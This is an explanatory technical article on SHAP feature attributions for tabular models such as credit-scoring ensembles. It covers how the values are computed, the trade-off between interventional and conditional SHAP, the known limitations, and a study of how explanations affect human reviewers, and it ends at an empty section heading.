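# Checking SHAP feature attributions for tabular models: faithfulness, stability and randomisation tests

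## What a SHAP value is and how it is computed

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based the method on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players.

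SHAP is commonly used with tabular models, which take one row of a table at a time. In a credit model, each row is an applicant, each column is a feature such as income or existing debt, and the output might be the probability that the applicant defaults. Many tabular models are ensembles of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, which have too many branches for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction by reading them.

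Suppose such a model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.70, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the model is trained, without changing it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who is told that savings, employment history and the length of the credit were the main factors. Such an answer is based on an attribution, a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to the prediction. This attribution is local because it applies to one row, whereas a global attribution describes the model as a whole. In the clinical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a global method gives age one fixed score, while a local method gives it a different score for each patient.

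### The Shapley formula

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's fair pay is a weighted average of how much the profit changes when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit.

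Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so the calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ (a "coalition") are known. The usual rule fills in the unknown features from a single reference row, or fills them in from many rows of background data and averages the outputs. Interventional SHAP fills them in without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP takes the known features into account, and the two give different answers when features are correlated.

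Once $v$ is fixed, the SHAP value of feature $i$ in a model with $d$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The square bracket holds the change in output when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The sum runs over every coalition that leaves $i$ out. The fraction is a probability: if the features become known one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, $i$ comes first a third of the time and last a third of the time, and each of the two remaining coalitions has weight one sixth. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival, over all orders of arrival.

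A credit model with two features is small enough to do by hand. Let $A$ be 1 if the applicant has a late payment and $B$ be 1 if the applicant has high debt, and let the predicted probability of default be

$$f = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.30AB$$

The applicant has $A = B = 1$ and the reference row has $A = B = 0$. There are four coalitions:

| Known features | Row given to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
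| none | A = 0, B = 0 | 0.10 |
| A | A = 1, B = 0 | 0.30 |
| B | A = 0, B = 1 | 0.20 |
| A and B | A = 1, B = 1 | 0.70 |

If A arrives before B, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If A arrives after B, it raises the output from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of 0.50. The average is 0.35. B raises the output by 0.10 if it arrives first and by 0.40 if it arrives last, an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.60, which is the applicant's prediction of 0.70 minus the reference prediction of 0.10.

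If the late payment (A) were removed from this applicant's record and the high debt stayed, the prediction would fall from 0.70 to 0.20, a drop of 0.50. A's SHAP value is only 0.35 because it includes half of the 0.30 interaction, while removing A eliminates all of it. The SHAP value is therefore not the amount the applicant's predicted risk would fall without the late payment.

### Why this formula and no other

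Shapley proved that only this formula has four particular properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) state for features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. First, the values sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction (additivity to the prediction, which game theorists call efficiency). Second, two features that change the output identically in every coalition get equal values (symmetry). Third, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. Fourth, the values are linear in $v$, so if a bank averages two models, the SHAP values of the average are the averages of the two models' SHAP values.

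In the loan model, these properties allow only one answer. The value function minus the reference prediction is a sum of three simple games. The first is worth 0.20 whenever A is known, the second is worth 0.10 whenever B is known, and the third is worth 0.30 only when both are known. In the first game, B changes nothing and gets zero, so A must get the whole 0.20. For the same reason, B gets the whole 0.10 in the second game. In the third, A and B are interchangeable, so each gets 0.15. By linearity, we can add these shares, which gives A 0.35 and B 0.25. The core of the general proof is that any value function breaks up into games of this kind in exactly one way.

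Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different set of properties: local accuracy (additivity again), missingness (an absent feature gets an attribution of zero) and consistency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall.

All of this holds for a given $v$, but the theorem does not determine how to define $v$. Two analysts who define it differently can therefore compute different but valid SHAP values for the same applicant. The zero property applies only to features that never change $v$. Under conditional SHAP, a feature that the model ignores can change $v$ through its correlation with another feature, so it can receive a nonzero SHAP value.

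### The cost of exact values

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so $d$ features give $2^d$ coalitions, and each extra feature doubles that number. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions and twenty give 1,048,576. Each coalition needs a prediction for every background row, so with 100 background rows, a twenty-feature model needs about 105 million predictions to explain one applicant. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty features. Chen and colleagues add that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

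One way to avoid this is to evaluate only a sample of the coalitions, which works for any model. The other is to exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper, takes the sampling route. (Lundberg and Lee weren't the first to sample. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an earlier sampling method for explaining individual predictions by Shapley values.) KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. Write each coalition as a string of ones and zeros, one for known and zero for unknown, and fit a linear function of that string to the outputs $v(S)$. If each coalition has the weight

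$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

then the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces this result to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must pass through both points. The intercept is therefore the reference prediction, and the coefficients sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction. In the loan example, this means $\phi_A + \phi_B = 0.60$. The other two coalitions have equal weight, so the fit minimises $(0.20 - \phi_A)^2 + (0.10 - \phi_B)^2$. Substituting $\phi_B = 0.60 - \phi_A$ gives a minimum at $\phi_A = 0.35$, as before.

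With more features, the weights become very uneven. In a ten-feature model, a coalition with one known feature has weight 0.1, seventy times the weight of a coalition with five. Very small and very large coalitions isolate a feature's effect most cleanly, and KernelSHAP can cover them first because there are few of them. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP enumerates all coalitions of a given size where the budget allows and samples the others at random. If the budget exceeds the number of coalitions other than the empty and full ones, it enumerates them all.

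The documentation of the SHAP software package gives the default budget as 2,048 plus twice the number of features. Setting that against the number of coalitions shows where the sampling begins:

| Features | Coalitions (without empty and full) | Default budget | Largest share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 254 | 2,064 | all |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | about half |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% |
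| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 2,108 | 0.0002% |

So on default settings the choice of coalitions becomes random at twelve features. The threshold differs in other software. R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* page describes a package that is exact for up to eight features, given the chosen background data, and uses sampling for more than eight.

Randomness also enters through the background data if the analyst draws those rows at random. Hwang and colleagues point out that either a new draw of background rows or a new random seed can change the attribution, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the exact value.

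The choice of coalitions matters more for some models than for others. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the value function is purely additive, the KernelSHAP estimate is exact as soon as the sampled coalitions are varied enough to identify the coefficients. The loan model would meet the additivity condition without its $0.30AB$ term. Coalition sampling error comes from interactions between features, so a model with strong interactions needs more sampled coalitions.

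Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement (the features it left out), which improves the estimates with little extra computation. *PolySHAP* (2026) ranks it as the most effective of the known refinements and proves that it is equivalent to adding pairwise interactions to the regression. Chen and colleagues tested several estimators against exact SHAP values on models built with XGBoost, a library for tree ensembles. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that allocate more samples to the noisier features did better.

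KernelSHAP's regression forces the values to sum correctly, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual values are accurate. Since version 0.47.0, the package by default selects ten features and leaves the rest at zero. In a thirty-feature model, at least twenty features therefore get a zero, and the model may still use some of them.

### TreeSHAP

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a way to compute SHAP values for tree models without sampling coalitions. The method relies on $v(S)$ being easy to calculate for a tree. The algorithm sends the row down the tree, following the row's own branch at splits on known features. At splits on unknown features, it takes both branches and averages their results, weighting each by the number of training rows that went that way.

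Their example is a small tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, with a quarter of the training rows in each of the four leaves. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected output is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when either one is known and 80 when both are, so each symptom gets a SHAP value of 30. In a second version of the model, a cough adds 10 to the risk whether or not there is fever. The SHAP value for cough rises to 35 and the value for fever stays at 30, as consistency requires. The Saabas method, an older heuristic, uses only the order in which the tree splits. The original tree splits on fever first and the altered tree on cough first, so the Saabas value for cough drops from 40 to 25 although cough now matters more.

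Repeating the calculation for every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes down the tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each leaf, and applies the Shapley weights there. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features, this reduces the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$, which is no longer exponential in the number of features. In the 2018 tests, explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

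A second version of TreeSHAP uses background data. It runs the applicant's row through the tree with each background row in turn, computes exact SHAP values for each pair, and averages them. In the SHAP package, this version is named "interventional" and the version based on training counts is named "tree_path_dependent". The default is "auto", so anyone reproducing an attribution has to find out which version ran.

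TreeSHAP returns the same values every time if the model, the TreeSHAP version and any background rows are fixed. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports "zero estimation variability" and estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get low-variance values for its kidney-disease data, which had 333 features. The values can still vary with the choice of background rows. The paper's experiments used 200, and a different 200 would have given somewhat different values. Chen and colleagues classify the training-count version as free of variance but biased, because its branch proportions only approximate the conditional averages they replace.

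### LIME and gradient attributions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, fits a linear model around the row in question and uses its coefficients as the attribution. To fit this model, it generates randomly altered copies of the row, records the original model's output for each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the row. Because the copies are random, LIME's results vary from run to run. Lundberg and Lee showed that its regression has the same form as KernelSHAP's, but with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so the coefficients are generally not Shapley values and need not add up to the prediction. In the loan model, if we use all four possible rows and halve a row's weight for each feature that differs from the applicant's, the fitted coefficients are 0.40 for late payment and 0.30 for high debt. They sum to 0.70, although the output rose by only 0.60.

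Gradient attributions use the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the given row. They suit neural networks and other smooth models, but are useless for an ordinary decision tree because its output is flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between. If A and B could vary continuously, the slopes at the applicant's row would be 0.50 and 0.40. These add up to 0.90, well above the 0.60, because they describe only the point where the interaction is at full strength. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the reference row to the applicant and multiplies it by the change in that feature. Here that gives 0.35 and 0.25, the same as SHAP, though the two methods can differ on other models. Neither a plain gradient nor Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference row involves random sampling.

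### From one row to the whole model

Analysts usually turn local SHAP values into a global measure by taking the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of $|\phi_i|$ over all rows. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises the prediction for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half could average to zero. Suppose the four combinations of A and B are equally common among a bank's applicants. Late payment has SHAP values of 0, 0.20, 0 and 0.35 across them, so its mean absolute value is 0.1375. The mean absolute value for high debt is 0.0875.

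In the fever and cough example, this measure ranked cough above fever after the change, and so did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the model's error grows. Two measures built into many tree packages, the number of splits on a feature and the total reduction in training loss from those splits, got the order wrong. However, any average hides rare, large effects. Lundberg and colleagues found medical measurements with low global importance that mattered a great deal for a few individuals, so a low mean is a poor reason to dismiss a feature in one applicant's case.

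### Measuring how alike two attributions are

Comparing attributions, whether from two runs, two methods or two models, takes a measure of similarity. Three are in common use. Euclidean distance compares the numbers themselves. For attributions $\phi$ and $\psi$ it is $\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \psi_i)^2}$, which is zero when they are identical and has the same units as the model's output. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Rank the features in each attribution by absolute value, and let $r_i$ and $s_i$ be the two ranks of feature $i$. If there are no ties,

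$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ most important features that the two attributions share.

These measures can give very different results for the same pair of attribution vectors. Suppose one run on a five-feature model gives (0.30, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.02) and another gives (0.30, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.02). The Euclidean distance is 0.028, less than a tenth of the largest value. But the second and fourth features have swapped ranks, so the rank correlation is only 0.6 and the top-2 overlap is one half. Hwang and colleagues argue for comparing ranks because people mostly see attributions as a short list of top reasons. An applicant given two reasons for a refusal would get a different second reason from each of these runs.

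## Deciding what the attribution should be faithful to

An auditor has to decide what an attribution should describe before measuring anything, because whether the attribution is right depends on that choice. A similarity measure only shows whether two attributions agree.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. They were writing about language models, but the distinction matters just as much for tabular models. Suppose a credit model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode. An attribution that puts income and existing debt at the top would seem sensible to a loan officer but would be wrong about the model. The officer might take the correct attribution, with the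 postcode at the top, for a mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement is not a valid test of faithfulness. A loan officer who approves of an attribution has compared it with what they know about borrowers, without knowing what the model does.

### The model, the data and the causes

An attribution can describe the fitted model, meaning how the output changes with the inputs. It can also describe the data, meaning how well each column predicts the model's output, even if the model doesn't use that column. Loan applicants often want to know about causes instead, such as whether paying off a debt would make them less likely to default.

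SHAP values don't supply that causal account. An applicant who pays off a debt also changes their savings and monthly outgoings, and neither kind of SHAP value accounts for those effects. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. The word "interventional" in interventional SHAP refers only to changing the model's inputs.

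That leaves the model and the data, and the choice between them is a choice of value function. (Papers also call interventional SHAP "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional SHAP "observational" or "on-manifold".)

### An example with a duplicated column

Suppose columns B and C are identical in every row, perhaps because a bank imported the same late-payment flag from two sources. Each is 1 for half of the applicants. The model reads only B:

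$$f = 0.10 + 0.40B$$

The average prediction is 0.30. For an applicant with $B = C = 1$ the prediction is 0.50, which leaves 0.20 to divide between the two columns.

| Known features | Interventional value function | Conditional value function |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the row for C differs. Interventional SHAP fills in B without regard to C, so B is 1 half the time and the average stays at 0.30. Conditional SHAP takes into account that B always equals C, so B must be 1 and the output is 0.50.

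Under interventional SHAP, B therefore contributes 0.20 whether it is added first or last, and C contributes nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.20 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever column is added first contributes 0.20 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.10.

An interventional SHAP value describes the effect of entering the applicant's value in a column while the unknown columns vary as they do in the background data. A conditional SHAP value describes how much our best estimate of the model's output changes when we learn the applicant's value. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reads column C needs the interventional value, which is zero here. Someone who wants to know which columns carry information about the predicted risk needs the conditional values, which give the two columns equal shares.

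### The case for interventional SHAP

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the model itself as a causal system. The model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect one another among real borrowers. Setting some inputs by hand doesn't change the joint distribution of the others, so the features that were not set should be sampled from that distribution without conditioning on the ones that were. This argument requires no causal knowledge of the outside world.

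Janzing and colleagues' main example against conditional SHAP is also a duplicated column, which gets credit although the model ignores it. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values with conditional averages and used unconditional ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional averages are the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to try to bring them closer to the conditional ones.

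In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included it among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and gave less to features that the model does use.

They also tested which kind of SHAP would help a refused applicant. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they set the top features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell much further with the interventional ranking.

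For a linear model, this result follows from the algebra. The interventional SHAP value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. This is also how far the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its average. So the experiment illustrates what interventional SHAP measures, but it isn't independent evidence that the method works.

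### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that $v(S)$ should be our best estimate of the model's output when we know only the features in $S$. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average. They warn that columns in real tables are rarely independent, and that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, so this won't persuade anyone who rejects those values as the target. They also propose adding up the SHAP values of dependent features and reporting the total for the group, which is useful to both sides. B and C together get 0.20 under either value function.

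Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested whether conditional SHAP describes the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional SHAP values, averaged over the data.

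In their most worrying experiment for an auditor, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for dependence on sex. The two versions made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data, and their conditional SHAP values for sex were similar, but the global interventional value for sex was zero in the fine-tuned version. The zero is correct for the sex column itself, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the model no longer treated men and women differently. An auditor can test that directly by comparing predictions for the two groups.

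Conditional SHAP also did better in the second experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, which imitated a search for genes that affect drug response. They used 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. With a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. However, interventional SHAP did about as well with an Elastic Net regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

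Conditional SHAP also requires estimates of conditional averages that are hard to obtain, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains. In the duplicated-column example we know that B equals C, but in a real table the analyst has to model how the unknown features depend on the known ones for every coalition. Any error in this second model affects the SHAP values.

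### Rows that could not exist

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic rows. The software combines some feature values from the applicant's row with others from a background row. When features are correlated, the combined row may describe, for example, a retired child. The training data contain no rows like this, so they don't constrain the model's output on them.

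The duplicated columns show how much this can matter. Take any model that outputs 0.50 when B and C are both 1 and 0.10 when both are 0. Let its output be $u$ on the impossible row $B=1, C=0$ and $w$ on the impossible row $B=0, C=1$. Working through the four coalitions gives

$$\phi_B = 0.10 + \frac{u - w}{4}, \qquad \phi_C = 0.10 - \frac{u - w}{4}$$

The model that uses only B has $u = 0.50$ and $w = 0.10$, so its SHAP values are 0.20 for B and 0 for C, as before. A model with $u = 0$ and $w = 1$ makes the same prediction for every real applicant, but its SHAP values are −0.15 for B and 0.35 for C.

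Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, where prices are in thousands of dollars and average about 22.5. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the SHAP value for property tax was 448. The predictions used to calculate that value included one of −1,000. This regression had the best test performance of their three models, so good test performance does not rule out the problem. The other two models, a neural network and a random forest, were little affected.

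Interventional SHAP can also give wrong explanations for tree models, even though a random forest can't output −1,000, because it averages outcomes from its training rows. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 rows with 20 features that normally move together. They made 1% of the rows outliers by having the first five features break the pattern. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every row correctly. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP was wrong about a quarter of the time with very little noise in the data and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Its mixing of rows had itself created outliers, which the forest flagged. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate.

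That test favoured conditional SHAP in two ways. The researchers took the "correct" answer from how they had generated the rows, not from how the forest worked. They also knew the true distribution of the data and could sample from it, which an auditor of real data can't do.

The training-count version of TreeSHAP takes some dependence between features into account but does not avoid the problem. In the LSD experiment, its values roughly followed the interventional ones. Aas and colleagues found that this version can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

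For an audit of a particular model, interventional SHAP is the better starting point, because an exact calculation always gives zero to a column that the model doesn't use. The auditor should also save the model's outputs on the mixed rows, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, and compare them with its outputs on real rows. If the outputs on the mixed rows are far outside the usual range, the SHAP values depend on behaviour that no applicant will encounter. Conditional SHAP is worth adding if other columns might be standing in for one the model doesn't use.

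### Background data and output scale

The choice of background data determines the reference prediction that the applicant is compared with. In the model $f = 0.10 + 0.40B$, the SHAP value of B for an applicant with $B = 1$ is 0.20 if the background is all applicants. If the auditor uses only approved applicants, and one in ten of them has $B = 1$, the reference prediction is 0.14 and the SHAP value is 0.36. If the background contains only applicants with $B = 1$, the SHAP value is zero. All three values are correct for their backgrounds. Someone who asks why the bank refused them when it accepted others probably wants the comparison with approved applicants.

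A SHAP value of zero can result from the baseline used for comparison, even when the model uses the feature. In a linear model, for example, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the coefficient.

For a classifier, the auditor must also choose between probability and log-odds. Log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1, so going from a probability of 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.70, about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.67. This stretching can change the order of the features. In a model with three features X, Y and Z, the SHAP value of X minus that of Y is the average of two differences, X alone against Y alone and X with Z against Y with Z. If one difference is positive and the other negative, the choice of scale can change which is larger, and therefore which feature ranks higher.

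| Comparison | Output with X | Output with Y | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| With Z | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Average | | | −0.02 | 0.25 |

Y gets the larger SHAP value on the probability scale, but X does on the log-odds scale. By default, the SHAP package explains a tree model's raw output, which for boosted-tree classifiers is usually the log-odds. If a bank states its cut-off as a probability and talks to customers about probabilities, its explanations should use the probability scale. Log-odds suit an audit of a logistic regression, because the model is additive on that scale and there are no interactions to divide between features.

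### Redundant columns and interactions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither value function gives a satisfactory measure of importance. They object that interventional SHAP uses unrealistic rows and that redundant columns change the result of conditional SHAP.

The second problem appears if the earlier model also has an independent feature E, so that $f = 0.10 + 0.40B + 0.30E$, and E is 1 half the time. For an applicant with every feature equal to 1, E has a SHAP value of 0.15. If the analyst explains only B and E, B ranks first with 0.20. If the analyst also includes the duplicate column C, conditional SHAP gives B and C 0.10 each, so E ranks first even though the model and its predictions are the same.

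These two objections apply only when features depend on each other. A third applies when features interact, because one number per feature can't represent an interaction. In the earlier loan model, for instance, the late payment's attribution of 0.35 doesn't show that its effect depended on high debt. None of these objections applies if the features are independent and the model is additive.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a flaw, because each suits a different purpose. This addresses the objection that SHAP has no single right answer, but not the problems of unrealistic rows and interactions. Another response is to report what the SHAP values leave out. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the values in a way that connects the interventional and conditional versions. It also describes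 Shapley residuals, which measure interactions for interventional SHAP and dependence between features for conditional SHAP.

### Features that cannot change the prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines relevance logically, using sets of features whose values guarantee the model's prediction whatever values the other features have. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee, and a feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set. The paper shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero SHAP value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

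A model with two yes-or-no features, P and Q, shows this. The model outputs 1 whenever P is 1. When P is 0, it outputs 4 if Q is 0 and 0 if Q is 1. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 1.5. For a row with $P = Q = 1$, the value of P guarantees an output of 1, so Q is irrelevant. But P's SHAP value is zero, because adding P first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 and adding it last raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Q's SHAP value is −0.5, because adding Q first lowers the expected output by 1 and adding it last changes nothing.

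This happens when the model does use Q, and Q affects the prediction for some rows, but Q can't affect it when P has the value it has in this row. Correlated columns aren't the cause, because P and Q are independent and interventional and conditional SHAP therefore agree.

SHAP values are averages over coalitions, so they don't test which features guarantee a prediction. If an auditor needs to know which facts were sufficient for a refusal, SHAP values can give the wrong list. A different value function would fix this example. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. P then gets all the credit and Q gets none, but the values no longer show how much the output moved.

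### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who has only an attribution and wants to infer how a small change in one feature would affect the prediction. For example, the user might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk.

A model with one feature shows why this can fail. Its SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. Suppose the applicant's feature value is 0.5 and the background has two rows, with values 0 and 1. Two models both output 0.2 at 0, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 1, so both give a SHAP value of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. But as the feature increases from 0.5 to 0.6, one model's output rises to 0.6 and the other's falls to 0.4, so you can't tell from the SHAP value which way the prediction would move.

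The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the prediction. The methods must also handle models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature, by giving each feature the value that its own function would give it. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

There are also two conditions:

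- The feature can take values in an interval that extends beyond the small range the user is interested in, and some of the background data lie in the part of that interval outside the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

For any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, the same total as random guessing. Both are worst-case figures across all models in the class.

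The theorem covers only attribution methods with the two properties, and only inferences about local changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. As stated, the theorem does not cover tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps. Tree ensembles can still have the same problem, since a few splits are enough to build both models in the example above.

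To check whether the worst case arises in models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approval, and explained 20 test rows per dataset. They used the SHAP values to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on these datasets, but not reliably.

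These results count against the common reading of a SHAP value as an estimate of the slope, but not against its accuracy as a Shapley value. A positive SHAP value means that the applicant's feature value gives a higher output than the background values do, averaged over coalitions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the common reading, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

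They suggest querying the model directly instead. To see whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk, the auditor can raise the income and compare the predictions. A guarantee takes more work when many features may change together. In their example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can change, about 20,000 predictions, a small number for most tabular models, are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

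*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on complex functions and offers no way forward, although the direct queries are one. The paper's own impossibility result needs only simple functions and one group of correlated features, and its remedy is to attribute the prediction to groups of features.

### Whether the choice matters to users

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of SHAP formulation affects people who review cases in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from two datasets on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. They used a logistic regression and a tree ensemble for each dataset.

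Participants saw the model's score and a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values, with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The design was blinded and randomised, and some cases came without an explanation. The screen stayed the same so that only the formulation varied.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from cases without an explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all participants.

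| Source of values for unknown features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The column's mean | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Evenly spread over a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Background rows (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Rows similar to the known features (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
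| Altered rows that reach a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy. The standard errors for accuracy were around 0.2, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But confidence and clarity depended on the formulation. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater with conditional SHAP than without an explanation, while the increase for interventional SHAP was within the margin of error. Scores for faithfulness and similar properties did not predict which explanations people found clear or which made them confident.

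Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate each formulation quickly. The networks' top feature matched that of a careful KernelSHAP calculation 80% of the time for interventional SHAP, but only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP, the formulation that raised confidence the most.

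## Measuring faithfulness to the model

Once an auditor has chosen the value function, the background data and the output scale, each feature has one correct SHAP value. Some faithfulness scores measure how far the software's output is from that value. Others measure how well an attribution predicts the model's response when its inputs change, and even exact SHAP values can score poorly on these. An auditor who confuses the two kinds of score may mistake a property of the model for a software error.

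### Models with known contributions

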